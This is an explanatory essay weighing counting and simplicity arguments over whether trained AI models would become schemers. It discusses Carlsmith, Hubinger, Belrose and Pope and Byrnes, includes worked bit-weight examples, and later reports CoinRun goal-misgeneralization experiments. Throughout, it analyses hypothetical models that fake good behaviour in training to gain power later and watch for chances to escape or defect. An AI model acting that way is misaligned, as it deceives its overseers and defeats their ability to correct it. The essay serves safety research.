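Gyges's main target is the argument that AI will almost inevitably kill everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Gyges accepts this as a rough claim about what is possible, but objects when people infer from the size of the space of possible minds that a friendly one is very unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky has written of a space of minds a million bits wide, which would contain 2^1,000,000 possibilities. But developers start with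 existing systems and enormous amounts of human writing, and can study each system before they build the next, so they aren't picking from that space at random.

That is a strong objection to reasoning from all possible minds. It is weaker against the argument for scheming, which concerns only systems that do well in training. Evolution favours proteins that work, which is the property the creationist's calculation concerns. Training rewards good behaviour, but a competent schemer also behaves well during training, so the rewards alone don't distinguish it from an honest system, just as feedback on 60 bits doesn't determine the other 40. Gyges calls Yudkowsky's related claim that goals have "unbounded degrees of freedom" a better argument, though still a counting argument. Answering it would require showing that the network's starting point and structure favour good goals when the rewards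 don't.

### What a weighted argument counts

It isn't obvious that weighing the possibilities correctly is still counting. For Belrose, the correct calculation uses the distribution from which engineers draw a network's starting parameters, rather than ordinary volume, which gives regions of parameter space of equal size equal weight. This calculation doesn't appeal to indifference, so Belrose wouldn't call it a counting argument, though the disagreement may be partly about words.

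Hubinger replies that one can derive a preference for simplicity from indifference. A universal computer runs a random program, as in the example of the monkey at the typewriter, but fair coin tosses supply each bit. A particular 20-bit program is then 2⁵⁰ times as likely as a particular 70-bit one, as in the line exercise. Requiring the program to stop eventually gives the Solomonoff prior, a theoretical standard that favours functions with short programs.

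Belrose knows the derivation but doesn't think "indifference" is the right name for a distribution that so strongly favours short programs. Both descriptions are accurate, because the coin tosses make all sequences of a given length equally likely, but the functions have very unequal probabilities since some need fewer bits than others.

The more important disagreement is over whether any of this applies to neural networks. Belrose argues that SGD adjusts the parameters of a network whose structure, size and running time are fixed, and doesn't search through programs of different lengths. Hubinger replies that he usually considers algorithms of a fixed size, and that he used program length only to show the error in the overfitting parody. In his view, any reasonable formal model of training should at least predict that networks generalize. But a model can predict this and still be wrong about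 scheming, since many distributions give the line a higher probability than the lookup table.

Fair coin tosses also don't remove the need to choose a language. The Solomonoff prior, like Kolmogorov complexity, depends on which universal computer one picks, as Neth (2022) explains in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*. We could design a computer with a special 10-bit command that prints our 70-bit lookup table, and the prior would then favour the table over the line. Neth notes that different Solomonoff priors converge as the data accumulate, so the choice matters less for predicting more data of the same kind. This convergence helps little with scheming if the scheming behaviour never appears in the training data.

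Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, argues in the later discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing. Many sentences start with "The goal is", and only one of them is "The goal is helpfulness". "The goal is" is also shorter than the full sentence. Similarly, if a program specifies only the first part and takes its goal from whatever random bits come next, there are more ways to write it because those bits can vary.

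In our 100-bit programs, suppose that "The goal is" takes 20 bits and the next 15 bits name the goal. Then 2⁸⁰ programs have this form, and 2⁶⁵ of them name helpfulness. Programs that name other goals outnumber those by 32,767 to one. The arithmetic is the same as for the exceptions to the line, where using bits to specify the details doesn't reduce the total count, because the total includes programs with any details.

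Byrnes can accept that networks generalize because he thinks the training data constrain goals and lookup tables differently. A lookup table needs bits for every data point. He argues that a capable system with almost any goal would give the right answers in training in order to pursue that goal later, so the training data don't rule the goal out. He agrees that counting provides negligible evidence if this kind of scheming is unlikely for other reasons. His conclusion therefore depends on what capable systems would do and whether training leaves the goal to chance, neither of which follows from the equivalence between counting and simplicity.

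Another participant in the discussion asked what counting adds once we weight the possibilities by simplicity. Most lottery tickets lose, so a given ticket will probably lose, but this inference works because every ticket has the same chance. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Almost all guesses about its bias are wrong, yet we can be confident that its chance of heads is close to 0.6. If we treat the 101 values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 as equally likely before the tosses, the seven values from 0.57 to 0.63 have about 98% of the probability afterward.

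The reply was that we can still count, as long as we multiply by the relative probabilities. In other words,

total probability of a group = number of members × average probability per member

An argument from "most" only counts possibilities, and even an enormous majority of them can have little total probability, as the inaccurate functions did in Mingard and colleagues' experiment. Anyone who argues that schemers are more numerous therefore also has to show that the average schemer isn't correspondingly less probable.

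The participant who defended counting believes that every reasonable measure assigns most of the probability to systems that don't generalize as we want, and that the argument therefore passes this test. The other participant asked why the same reasoning doesn't rule out things that deep learning already does well. For example, language models follow instructions in other languages even when nearly all their training instructions were in English.

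## Saints, sycophants and schemers: the two readings applied to scheming

Whether schemers have most of the weight depends on what a schemer is and on which other systems would do equally well in training. Carlsmith uses the word more narrowly than people often do. He defines a training-gamer as a model that understands its training process and deliberately aims for high reward in it. A schemer is a training-gamer that does this to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems. A model that flatters its users because flattery has earned it reward may be deceptive, but it isn't a schemer unless the flattery is part of a plan to gain power.

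### Four kinds of model with the same reward

Carlsmith compares schemers with three other kinds of model that could get equally high reward. His example is a training process that rewards a model for getting gold coins during an episode.

| Kind of model | What it ultimately values | Why it gets high reward |
|---|---|---|
| Training saint | Gold coins during the episode | Training rewards exactly this |
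| Misgeneralized non-training-gamer | Something that nearly always comes with gold coins | It collects the coins along the way |
| Reward-on-the-episode seeker | The reward itself | It works out what earns reward |
| Schemer | Almost anything beyond the episode, such as paperclips over all time | It works out what earns reward, as a step towards power |

Before he starts to count, Carlsmith assumes that the model has goals and plans how to achieve them, understands its own training, and already gets high reward. He also assumes that behaving well in training is a good way for the model to gain power.

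He doubts that scheming would benefit a model, though. The usual argument is that SGD won't change the goals of a model that already gets high reward, so the goals survive until the model can act on them. But SGD keeps adjusting the parameters anyway. If a model would behave well in training whatever its long-term goal was, the training data no longer constrain that goal, and it could drift. A model that expected this would have less reason to scheme.

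Carlsmith takes this doubt into account in his overall estimate, which puts the probability of scheming at about 25%. He gives that figure for a model that is coherently goal-directed, understands its situation and is somewhat more capable than humans, and that developers have trained by standard methods on long real-world tasks. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1% or less. They don't attach the same conditions, so part of the gap may come from disagreement about whether future systems will meet them.

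### Strict and hazy counting

Belrose and Pope parodied the four-step argument that Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument. It improves on an older worry that training will probably produce a bad goal because nearly all possible goals are bad for people. But people build working cars, even though almost no arrangement of car parts makes one. The strict argument allows for this by counting only the models that get high reward.

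Carlsmith doesn't endorse the strict argument, because he can't see how to justify its final inference. The inference would follow if SGD were equally likely to select each individual model, but schemers and non-schemers differ in ways that might affect which SGD selects. He imagines a case with 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every goal that isn't schemer-like. If each step of SGD can halve the possibilities, 100 extra steps are enough to offset that ratio, and training a very large model may take more than a million steps.

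This works only if something determines which half SGD discards. If a schemer and a saint get the same reward and inductive bias favours neither, more training won't separate them. Carlsmith hopes they won't do equally well, because a schemer has to spend some of its effort on scheming.

Carlsmith is moved instead by what he calls the hazy counting argument. He reasons that there seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to become a schemer and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to think training will avoid schemers. The number of goals still matters. He wouldn't give the same weight to the possibility of a model that behaves well so that its developers get a raise, because so few goals would lead to that. But he doesn't convert the number into a probability. He calls the argument unprincipled and informal, and he suspects it may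 move him partly because the people around him take scheming seriously.

Belrose and Pope think the hazy argument fails for the same reason as the strict one. Just as there seem to be many ways to scheme, there seem to be many ways to overfit, and many researchers once found it plausible that networks would overfit for that reason, but networks generalize. In the later discussion, one of them added that the strict argument at least specifies which random process it is about.

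### Christs, Luthers and Pascals

Hubinger gave a more detailed version of the count a year before Carlsmith's report, in the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). He starts from an analogy by Ajeya Cotra, in which a child inherits a business and has to choose someone to run it. Saints want to help the child, sycophants want to please the child, and schemers want control of the business for their own purposes, but all three may do well at the interview.

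To make the count, Hubinger uses an analogy from Buck Shlegeris in which God wants people to follow the Bible. Jesus Christ follows it because he shares God's values. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to obey it, whatever it contains. Blaise Pascal would rather study mathematics, but he follows the Bible to stay out of hell. Hubinger assumes that training is so varied that a model can do well only if it fully understands what the trainers want. Models corresponding to the three figures then behave identically in training, so only inductive bias can determine which kind SGD produces.

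Hubinger counts essentially one Christ, because there is only one way to have exactly God's values. There are more Luthers, because they can rely on different but equivalent copies of the Bible, and far more Pascals, because a Pascal can care about anything in the long term. Hubinger concludes that a Pascal probably takes fewer bits to specify.

He then gives what he calls a slightly more concrete version of the same argument, in which a model consists of a world model, a planning procedure and a goal. Christs, Luthers and Pascals need much the same world model and planning procedure, so they differ mainly in how complex their goals are. A Christ's goal has to contain the whole training objective. A Luther's goal only has to point to the objective, but it must point correctly in every training situation. A simple pointer can fail, as when a duckling raised by a human follows the human because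 it follows the first thing it sees. A Pascal can have whichever long-term goal is simplest. If the trainers want something more complicated, a Christ's or a Luther's goal has to become more complex, while a Pascal's can stay about as simple as before.

A Pascal also has to know what the trainers want. Hubinger says it works this out while running, from the world model that all three kinds have, which takes extra time but no extra parameters. He accepts that a preference for fast algorithms would favour the honest models, but doubts that it would be practical for developers to use one. In a translation experiment, the smallest network that could fit the training data did worst on new data.

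His best guess is that SGD favours deceptive models by default, though he doesn't know by how much. He describes the trainers as some number of bits "underwater". If SGD favours schemers by 10 bits, or about a thousand to one, a small change to training might be enough to overcome that. If it favours them by 10,000 bits, developers may have to redesign training completely.

### What Hubinger was counting

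Belrose thought Hubinger was counting functions in the talk, or more exactly, groups of functions that correspond to the same goal. Hubinger replied that he usually thinks of it as counting infinite bit strings that represent programs. Turner objected that there can't be only one Christ if Hubinger was counting parameter settings, because rearranging a network's hidden units gives a huge number of copies of any model. Hubinger answered that he was explaining an argument at a very high level in a talk.

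Hubinger's talk doesn't make clear which reading he intends. He asks how many models there are in each class, which sounds like a count, but also how many bits it takes to specify one, which sounds like a measure. When a listener asked whether "model space" meant behaviour or parameters, he said that he usually meant either the weights or the function over all inputs, and that the mapping between them was "pretty close" to one-to-one. In the seven-bit network, the mapping is far from one-to-one. If it were one-to-one, counting functions would give the same forecast as measuring parameters, and we couldn't explain why the overfitting parody fails.

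One participant defended a more charitable reading, in which the bits measure how small a region of the starting distribution each kind of model occupies. The participant thought the claim about a single Christ was wrong on this reading, but that a similar argument was sound. A capable model computes many predictions about the distant future, but it needs to compute only one quantity that closely tracks reward. So if the model's goal were a random weighted combination of the quantities inside it, that goal would be far more likely to concern some long-run outcome than to match reward.

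This at least specifies a way of drawing goals, and it concerns the inside of a network instead of a list of conceivable aims. But it assumes that the model has a separate place for its goal and that training fills that place more or less at random from whatever the model computes. The participant acknowledged that people could reasonably contest the first assumption. The second is the same kind of assumption that failed for functions, and no experiment like Guess and Check supports it for goals.

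### An invented example in bits

A made-up example shows what a weighted comparison would require. Suppose there are 2²⁰ scheming goals (about a million), each of which takes 30 bits to specify, and each bit halves a goal's weight. Together they weigh

2²⁰ × 2⁻³⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰

If the one intended goal takes 40 bits, it weighs 2⁻⁴⁰, and schemers outweigh it by a factor of 2³⁰, or about a billion to one. In Hubinger's terms, the trainers are 30 bits underwater. His shortcut of comparing only the simplest goal in each class would give 2⁻³⁰ against 2⁻⁴⁰, or about a thousand to one. This ratio is smaller by a factor of about a million because the shortcut ignores the number of scheming goals.

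A schemer may also need machinery that a saint doesn't, for example to work out that good behaviour serves its goal and to recognize when it can safely stop. If this takes m extra bits, the lead shrinks to 2^(30 − m), so the intended goal is ahead if m is greater than 30.

The 40-bit figure is just as questionable. A model that understands what its trainers want already has the concept, so making that concept its goal may take only 8 more bits. The intended goal then has a weight of 2⁻⁸ and outweighs scheming four to one, even if scheming needs no extra machinery.

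That calculation favors the intended goal too much, because the model already has concepts of paperclips and staples as well. If existing concepts shorten the description of the intended goal, they should also shorten the descriptions of many of the scheming goals. A million different goals can't all have very short descriptions, but they could take 21 bits each. Their total weight would then be 1/2, and they would outweigh the intended goal by 128 to one.

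| Bits per scheming goal | Bits for the intended goal | Extra bits for scheming | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | 0 | Schemers lead by about a billion to one |
| 30 | 40 | 35 | Intended goal leads by 32 to one |
| 30 | 8 | 0 | Intended goal leads by 4 to one |
| 21 | 8 | 0 | Schemers lead by 128 to one |
| 21 | 8 | 10 | Intended goal leads by 8 to one |

The number of scheming goals is the same in every row, so it can't determine which side wins.

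The rule that each bit halves the weight is also an assumption. If each bit instead reduced the weight by a factor of 2^0.9, as in the calculation for networks with a weakened bias, the four-to-one lead in the third row would disappear and schemers would be very slightly ahead. If bits didn't affect the weight, schemers would lead by a million to one in every row, as in the original count. Nobody has measured how many scheming goals there are, how many bits any of them takes, how many bits scheming adds, or how strongly training penalizes a bit of this kind.

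### How much a simpler goal could save

Carlsmith also doubts arguments from simplicity, partly because people mean different things by the word. Hubinger means the length of a program that does what the network does, which depends on the programming language. Carlsmith prefers to count the network parameters an algorithm uses. He warns against a third use, in which "simpler" just means "more probable beforehand", because simple models are then more probable by definition and we learn nothing about schemers. Belrose and Pope make the same complaint.

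Carlsmith estimates how many parameters a simpler goal could save in a model with a trillion of them. If the model uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and has at least 10,000 such concepts, then honesty takes up at most about a million parameters. A schemer that didn't need the concept would save at most about a millionth of the model's capacity.

A schemer has to know what its trainers mean by honesty in order to fake it. The relevant measure is therefore the extra capacity a model needs to turn a concept it already has into a goal. Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. *Wabi-sabi* is probably harder to learn, but it isn't clear that someone who knows both needs more brain capacity to pursue it than to pursue pleasure.

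Some concepts might still be easier for the model to look up than others. Suppose it has 2⁵⁰ concepts. We could give each one a 50-bit label, so an efficient system needs at most 50 bits per concept on average. If each bit takes one parameter, a schemer with the goal that is easiest to look up saves about 50 parameters out of a trillion. Carlsmith concludes that the advantage is probably very small.

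Whether 50 bits is a small advantage depends on why simplicity matters. The explanation Carlsmith finds most convincing is that a simpler goal frees parameters the model can use to earn more reward. In that case, saving 50 parameters out of a trillion hardly matters. But he also mentions that SGD might favour simple functions regardless of reward, and cites Mingard and colleagues' work on random sampling. If SGD tends to find functions that occupy more volume in parameter space, and each extra bit of complexity halves that volume, then 50 bits make a difference of a factor of 2⁵⁰ in volume, or about 10¹⁵. So his calculation is good evidence against a large effect on reward, but it doesn't rule out a large difference in volume.

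Carlsmith's other objection is about the goals schemers would have. If SGD is strongly biased towards simple goals and the path it takes doesn't matter, it should produce schemers with the simplest possible long-term goal. If that happened to be maximizing hydrogen, we should expect schemers with that goal even when training was all about gold coins. He is sceptical of this. One could reply that concepts that are important in training are easier to turn into goals. But the intended goal and the reward are especially important in training, so this would make non-schemers simpler too. In the invented example, that is a reason to think the intended goal might take 8 bits to specify while most scheming goals take 30.

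Carlsmith notes that schemers, unlike other models, have to connect their long-term goal to good behaviour in training and watch for chances to escape or defect. Carlsmith guesses that this extra reasoning is a disadvantage that substantially outweighs any advantage from simpler goals, and that developers could increase the disadvantage, for example by putting models under more time pressure. Hubinger counts the reasoning only as running time, but Carlsmith thinks it may also take extra parameters, in which case m is above zero.

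### The volume of schemers

Turner asks how much of parameter space leads to scheming, which replaces all these separate guesses with one quantity. Answering this requires knowing how many ways there are to implement each behaviour, which is much harder than counting behaviours. Turner points out that anyone who could predict this for future networks and tasks could probably also make fundamental contributions to the theory of generalization. He also sees no reason to assume that a sound version of the counting argument exists.

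Hubinger agrees that nobody understands parameter space well enough to do this count, so he uses the most realistic stand-ins he can reason about, such as distributions that favour small circuits or fast programs. Belrose doesn't accept these stand-ins, and sees the idea that more parameter settings correspond to schemers than to saints as a substantive empirical claim that could easily be false.

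The seven-bit and image experiments could compare volumes because it was obvious which networks were accurate. To compare schemers with saints, researchers would first need to tell them apart, and by assumption they behave the same in training. Researchers would have to find situations in which a schemer would act on its plans, or learn to recognize those plans in the parameters. They would also have to start from the distribution of pretrained networks, for which no formula exists.

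Even a good estimate of volume would leave out arguments about the path that SGD takes, which Carlsmith complains that Belrose and Pope ignore. In one, a model picks up a long-term goal early in training, before it understands its situation, and only later realizes that good behaviour would serve that goal. In another, SGD turns a half-trained model into a schemer because a scheming goal is the nearest one that gets high reward. Counting is relevant to this second argument, because if scheming goals are common, one is more likely to be nearby. But the outcome then depends on how close each kind of goal is to the model's current parameters, and an intended goal that the model has half learned may be closer still.

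Turner's conclusion that the count provides almost no evidence applies to models that developers pretrain on text and then adjust lightly with human feedback. He explicitly excludes systems that developers train to act autonomously. Carlsmith's 25% estimate is for goal-directed models trained on long tasks. A reader could consistently accept Turner's optimism about the first kind of training and still worry about the second.

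### Bob and the restaurants

Carlsmith answered the overfitting analogy with a story. Bob went to a restaurant on Saturday, in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about his tastes, we should take seriously the possibility that he ate Chinese food. Then we learn that when Bob went out the week before, he played golf, although the city has 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room. Counting cinemas would have misled us about that outing, but Carlsmith doesn't think we should change our minds much about the restaurant.

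Overfitting corresponds to the cinema, so Carlsmith can defend a high initial probability for it. Someone who knew all the philosophical problems with the principle of indifference, but nothing about machine learning, wouldn't have been very surprised if networks had overfitted. It is a fact about SGD that they don't, and he doesn't see why that fact should make us confident that SGD avoids schemers.

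Suppose we think Bob is equally likely to pick a place at random from all those in the city or to pick one of the three types of place at random first. The probability that he ate Chinese food is then about 62%. His chance of playing golf was 9% if he picks places at random and 33% if he picks types first. After we learn about the golf, the probability that he picks places at random drops from 50% to 21%, and the probability of Chinese food drops to 46%, which is still high, as Carlsmith says.

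But golf was only moderately surprising, whereas in the addition example, a function drawn at random from those that fit has a chance of less than 1 in 10¹⁸⁵ of getting even half of 100 new problems right. Evidence that strong would all but rule out the idea that Bob picks places at random, and the probability of Chinese food would fall to 1/3, however many Chinese restaurants there are. By the same reasoning, if SGD treated goals as it treats functions, schemers would still deserve some weight as one of several kinds of model, but the number of schemers would add nothing to it. Equal shares for Carlsmith's four kinds would give schemers 25%, which happens to match his own estimate, though he reached it by weighing many other considerations. With Hubinger's three kinds, schemers would get a third, so equal shares for each kind are no less arbitrary than equal shares for each goal.

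Carlsmith could reply that SGD may not treat goals as it treats functions, just as Bob's taste in sport is a poor guide to his taste in food. The evidence about overfitting would then not count against the argument for scheming, but no experiments would support the argument's appeal to the number of goals.

He also asks what Belrose and Pope would put in place of indifference. If one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer, it seems right to give any particular resident about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the murderer, even though nobody designed the town to be fair, as people design dice. Belrose and Pope don't explain why. In the comments on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, its author tried refusing to name a probability when we know so little about how the outcome comes about. A commenter answered with an imaginary bet that pays a billion dollars if superintelligent AI spares humanity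 and costs one cent if it doesn't. Anyone who would take the bet has some probability in mind. The author accepted this, but would be reluctant to bet at close to even odds. This is enough for Carlsmith's hazy argument, which requires only substantial weight, not an exact figure.

### A property that SGD prefers and schemers lack

Carlsmith would find a different use of the overfitting evidence more interesting. Suppose we had seen Bob cross another city to find a Mexican restaurant when there were Chinese ones on every corner. That would be positive evidence about his taste in food. Similarly, if networks generalize because SGD prefers models with some property X, and schemers lack X, the success of deep learning is evidence against scheming. Carlsmith asks Belrose and Pope to say what X is and what it predicts about models that learn the wrong goal without scheming.

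Simplicity is the obvious candidate, since the common functions in the seven-bit network were all simple. But Carlsmith worries that it may favour schemers, for the reason Hubinger gives. Belrose and Pope respond with another parody. A network that overfits can do something very simple on new inputs, such as giving the same answer every time, whereas a network that generalizes has to do something complicated. By this reasoning, overfitting is simpler, and SGD should prefer it. Since this is false, they reject arguments of this form.

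Carlsmith objects that it isn't simple to fit the training data and then switch to a very different function everywhere else. The addition example supports his objection. A network that gives correct sums for the 992 training problems and 0 for all others has to distinguish those 992 problems from the rest of the 100 million. Listing them takes about 18,000 bits, on top of those needed to produce the right sums. Even a crude test that accepts all the training problems and half of the rest would need about 1,000 bits. A network that simply adds needs no such test. The parody includes only the simple part of the overfitting function and omits the bits needed for the switch.

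A schemer also has to switch, from good behaviour to pursuing its own goal, but it doesn't need a list of training examples to do this. It can use its understanding of its situation, which Carlsmith assumes all the models have. The switch may therefore add much less complexity to a schemer than to an overfitting network. The parody doesn't refute the simplicity argument for scheming, but its failure is a reminder to count the complexity of the switch, which is part of m in the invented example.

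Belrose and Pope also propose more specific candidates for X, including shallowness. They describe deep networks as ensembles of shallower ones, in which the long chains of if-then reasoning that scheming seems to involve would be hard to implement. This is reason to doubt that a network could scheme within a single pass from input to output, but a model that writes out its reasoning can work through a long chain in short steps. Byrnes argues in the comments that the discussion is about powerful systems, which we already assume can plan and deceive. If so, a bias against long chains of reasoning makes it harder for training to produce such a system at all, and has much less to do with whether the system schemes.

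Smoothness is a better candidate. Belrose and Pope say that networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could escape. The experiments with random transformers found such a bias, and it plausibly helps explain why networks generalize. It should matter most where the training data don't determine behaviour, as when a model gets a chance to escape that never came up in training.

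However, training also rewards many sharp changes in behaviour. One extra "not" in an instruction can reverse the correct response, and a good planner changes its plan when it learns one important fact. If a schemer's change of behaviour comes from the same planning ability that it uses for everything else, smoothness may count no more against it than against an honest planner. Smoothness would count against a schemer whose parameters contain a separate rule for when to defect.

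Belrose and Pope add that no plausible account of inductive bias supports scheming, and that systems more like neural networks don't scheme. The language areas of the human brain, for example, don't pretend to process language while pursuing a hidden aim. But those areas don't have long-term goals or know how they learn, so they don't meet the conditions under which Carlsmith expects scheming.

Perhaps the most natural candidate for X is behaving the same way on new inputs as in training. An overfitting network lacks this property, because it is right on the training inputs and wrong on new ones. A schemer seems to lack it too, since it behaves well in training and badly when it gets the chance. Carlsmith replies that a schemer is consistent in another sense, because it pursues the same goal in both situations. The overfitting evidence therefore counts against schemers if SGD selects for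 consistent behaviour, but not if SGD selects for consistent goals.

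## A game-playing agent and a coin: how goals differ from input-output functions

A network can keep pursuing the same goal in a new situation and still stop doing what its trainers wanted. The standard example comes from a video game called CoinRun. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) presented the game as a way to measure how well trained agents handle new levels. An agent is a network that chooses an action at each moment, and reinforcement learning adjusts its parameters to earn more reward. In CoinRun, the agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward.

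### Moving the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always next to the wall at the right-hand end. On test levels with the coin in a random place, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. They distinguish it from a failure of ability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

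Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, put the definition into symbols. Let π be the agent's policy (its way of choosing actions), R the intended reward, and R′ some other reward. The policies that earn the most of each are π^R and π^R′. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if

in training: π ≈ π^R′ ≈ π^R
in the new situation: π ≈ π^R′, but π^R′ is very different from π^R

In CoinRun, R is for getting the coin and R′ is for reaching the right-hand end.

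Armstrong and colleagues repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, managed 55.50%, so the trained agent probably ran into most of its coins by accident. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. The agents may not have ignored the coin completely, though. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it, and their agents missed it less often than that.

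When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for the coin in the test, and randomizing more levels increased this further. If an agent that always goes right still hits about 55% of moved coins, it loses less than 1% of its reward by ignoring the coin in 2% of levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level also went for coins elsewhere.

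Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a maze game to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and the agents learned to go to the corner. When the cheese instead appeared at random within a region around the corner during training, the agents still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

None of these agents overfitted in the usual sense. An agent that overfits does badly on new data of the same kind, whereas these agents handled unfamiliar levels competently. A level with the coin in the middle is data of a different kind. The experiments with addition, seven-bit functions and digits nearly all concerned new data of the same kind, so we can't use them to predict what happens here. Belrose and Pope cite work by John Miller and colleagues in which good performance usually carried over to test sets that look fairly different from the training set.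 That work is evidence about accuracy under moderate changes, but it doesn't cover a change that separates two goals that always coincided in training.

Counting functions also gives bad predictions in CoinRun. Suppose that in each of 50,000 new levels an agent can either go for the coin or ignore it. There are 2^50,000 possible combinations of choices, and fewer than 1 in 10^400 of them have the same choice in at least 60% of the levels. Counting therefore predicts that agents will go for the coin in about half the levels, with no pattern. The real agents mostly followed a single rule. Before the change to the training levels it was the wrong rule, "go right", and afterwards it was much closer to "get the coin".

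### Why a schemer is not a memorizer

This matters for the overfitting analogy because a schemer resembles the CoinRun agent more than it resembles a network that has memorized its training data. Such a network can do anything on new inputs, while a schemer has to plan competently in situations it has never met. The discovery that networks generalize therefore rules out many systems that would be incompetent outside training, but not competent systems with the wrong goal.

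Goal misgeneralization can only occur if the agent's skills generalize well. Langosco and colleagues give two conditions for it. The training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, because otherwise it tends to memorize sequences of actions that fail elsewhere. Some other goal must also correlate with the intended one in training and diverge from it later. They consider both conditions easy to meet in real problems but far from sufficient, and say the outcome depends mostly on whether the inductive bias of the network and the training method favours the other goal.

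Belrose and Pope can accept all of this. Their parody requires only that both arguments rest on an inference from what is numerous to what is likely, and both do. Schemers don't have to be like memorizers, so CoinRun doesn't save the counting argument for scheming. It does show that "networks learn the goals we intend" doesn't follow from "networks generalize", an inference that readers of the parody may be tempted to make.

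### Goals that earn the same reward

Moving a few coins worked because the two goals then earned different rewards. With a capable schemer, different goals might never earn different rewards because, as Byrnes said in the discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, it would give the correct answers whatever its goal was. An agent that cared only about going right, but understood that its trainers would alter it if it ignored coins, would collect every coin until training was over.

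The standard formula for updating on evidence shows what follows. For two goals A and B and training data D,

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The first ratio on the right-hand side compares how well each goal predicts the behaviour that training rewards. If A is getting the coin and B is going right, every coin that lies off the direct path raises this ratio. If B is a perfect schemer's goal, the ratio stays at 1 no matter how many coins the trainers move, so training does not change the odds.

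This removes the trainers' evidence, but it doesn't make the schemer more likely than the alternative. If the odds were a million to one against B before the data, they stay the same afterward. They depend on P(A)/P(B), a ratio of weights that nobody has measured. The formula also treats training as a draw from the possibilities that fit the data, and SGD sometimes departs from that.

Byrnes's argument also applies only to a system that understands its training and cares about what happens afterwards. He says this is far beyond CoinRun agents, and he isn't sure it is a good way to think about the best current language models either. Until a model has that understanding, moving the coin does distinguish between its possible goals. The same varied training might therefore do more good early, while the model still acts on whatever goal it has, than late, when it could hide that goal.

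### Simple is not the same as wanted

CoinRun suggests that the bias that makes networks generalize can also make bad goals more likely. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute goals that are easier to learn than the intended one, partly because a substitute may use features that are simpler or that the network's inductive bias prefers. In support, they cite Valle Pérez and colleagues' work on the parameter-function map, which also explains why networks avoid overfitting.

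The same preference for simple solutions that helps when the right answer is simple hurts when a simpler wrong answer fits the data. In the 27-setting unit, for example, "always 0" fit the data when the true function was AND. Wilson describes the preference as one for simpler solutions that are consistent with the data. In the coin game, always going right was consistent with the data until Langosco and colleagues moved some of the coins.

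Sometimes neither answer is obviously simpler or more correct. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it followed colour rather than shape. This would have been a success if the trainers had wanted gems or yellow things, so only their intention makes the agent's preference right or wrong.

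An agent can also learn a substitute goal because pursuing it leads to reward more often. In a task with keys and chests, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy, though even there it didn't match the reward perfectly. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

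Belrose and Pope write that deep learning is strongly biased towards networks that "generalize the way humans want", because otherwise it wouldn't be economically useful. One critic of the essay called this misleading. When a network generalizes badly, engineers look at what it did, guess what was missing from the data, add it and train again. The bias needn't have anything to do with what people want, since people have learned to work with it. The coin experiment follows this pattern. Someone noticed that the agents ran past the coin, and moving the coin in some training levels mostly corrected the behavior.

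The commercial success of deep learning shows that engineers can usually get the generalization they want when they can see the failures, which is more than counting alone would suggest. But this method depends on seeing the failures, and a schemer avoids showing them.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to resolve the ambiguity without any new rewards. Their agent explored 50 levels in which the coin had been moved, and a proprietary algorithm then proposed two possible rewards, one for reaching the end and one for getting the coin. A person picked the right one, which took a single bit of information. After further training, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of the levels. A version that pursued the average of the two rewards, without a human choosing between them, collected it in 65.42%.

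One bit is very little information for picking one goal out of all the conceivable ones. If only a few simple goals are serious candidates after training, choosing between them may take little information. We can't conclude that from one game, and the short list may partly reflect how the algorithm works. The person also has to recognize the right goal when the system presents it.

### From functions to goals

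Weighing functions by their parameters was the correction that worked for overfitting. To apply it to scheming, we need one more step, because goals are neither parameters nor functions. Just as many parameter settings give the same function, many functions can express the same goal. Two agents that both go for the coin may take different routes and still count as coin-seekers. So if D is a rule that assigns a goal to each function, the weight of a goal g is

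W(g) = the sum of P(f) over all functions f with D(f) = g

P(f) depends on the network and its starting distribution. D is a choice about how to describe behaviour, and changing it can change W(g) a great deal.

"Go right" and "go to the end wall" produce the same behaviour in every ordinary CoinRun level, so a rule based only on those levels counts them as one goal. Langosco and colleagues separated them by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. A more detailed rule would divide "go right" further, for example by what the agent does when a level also extends upwards.

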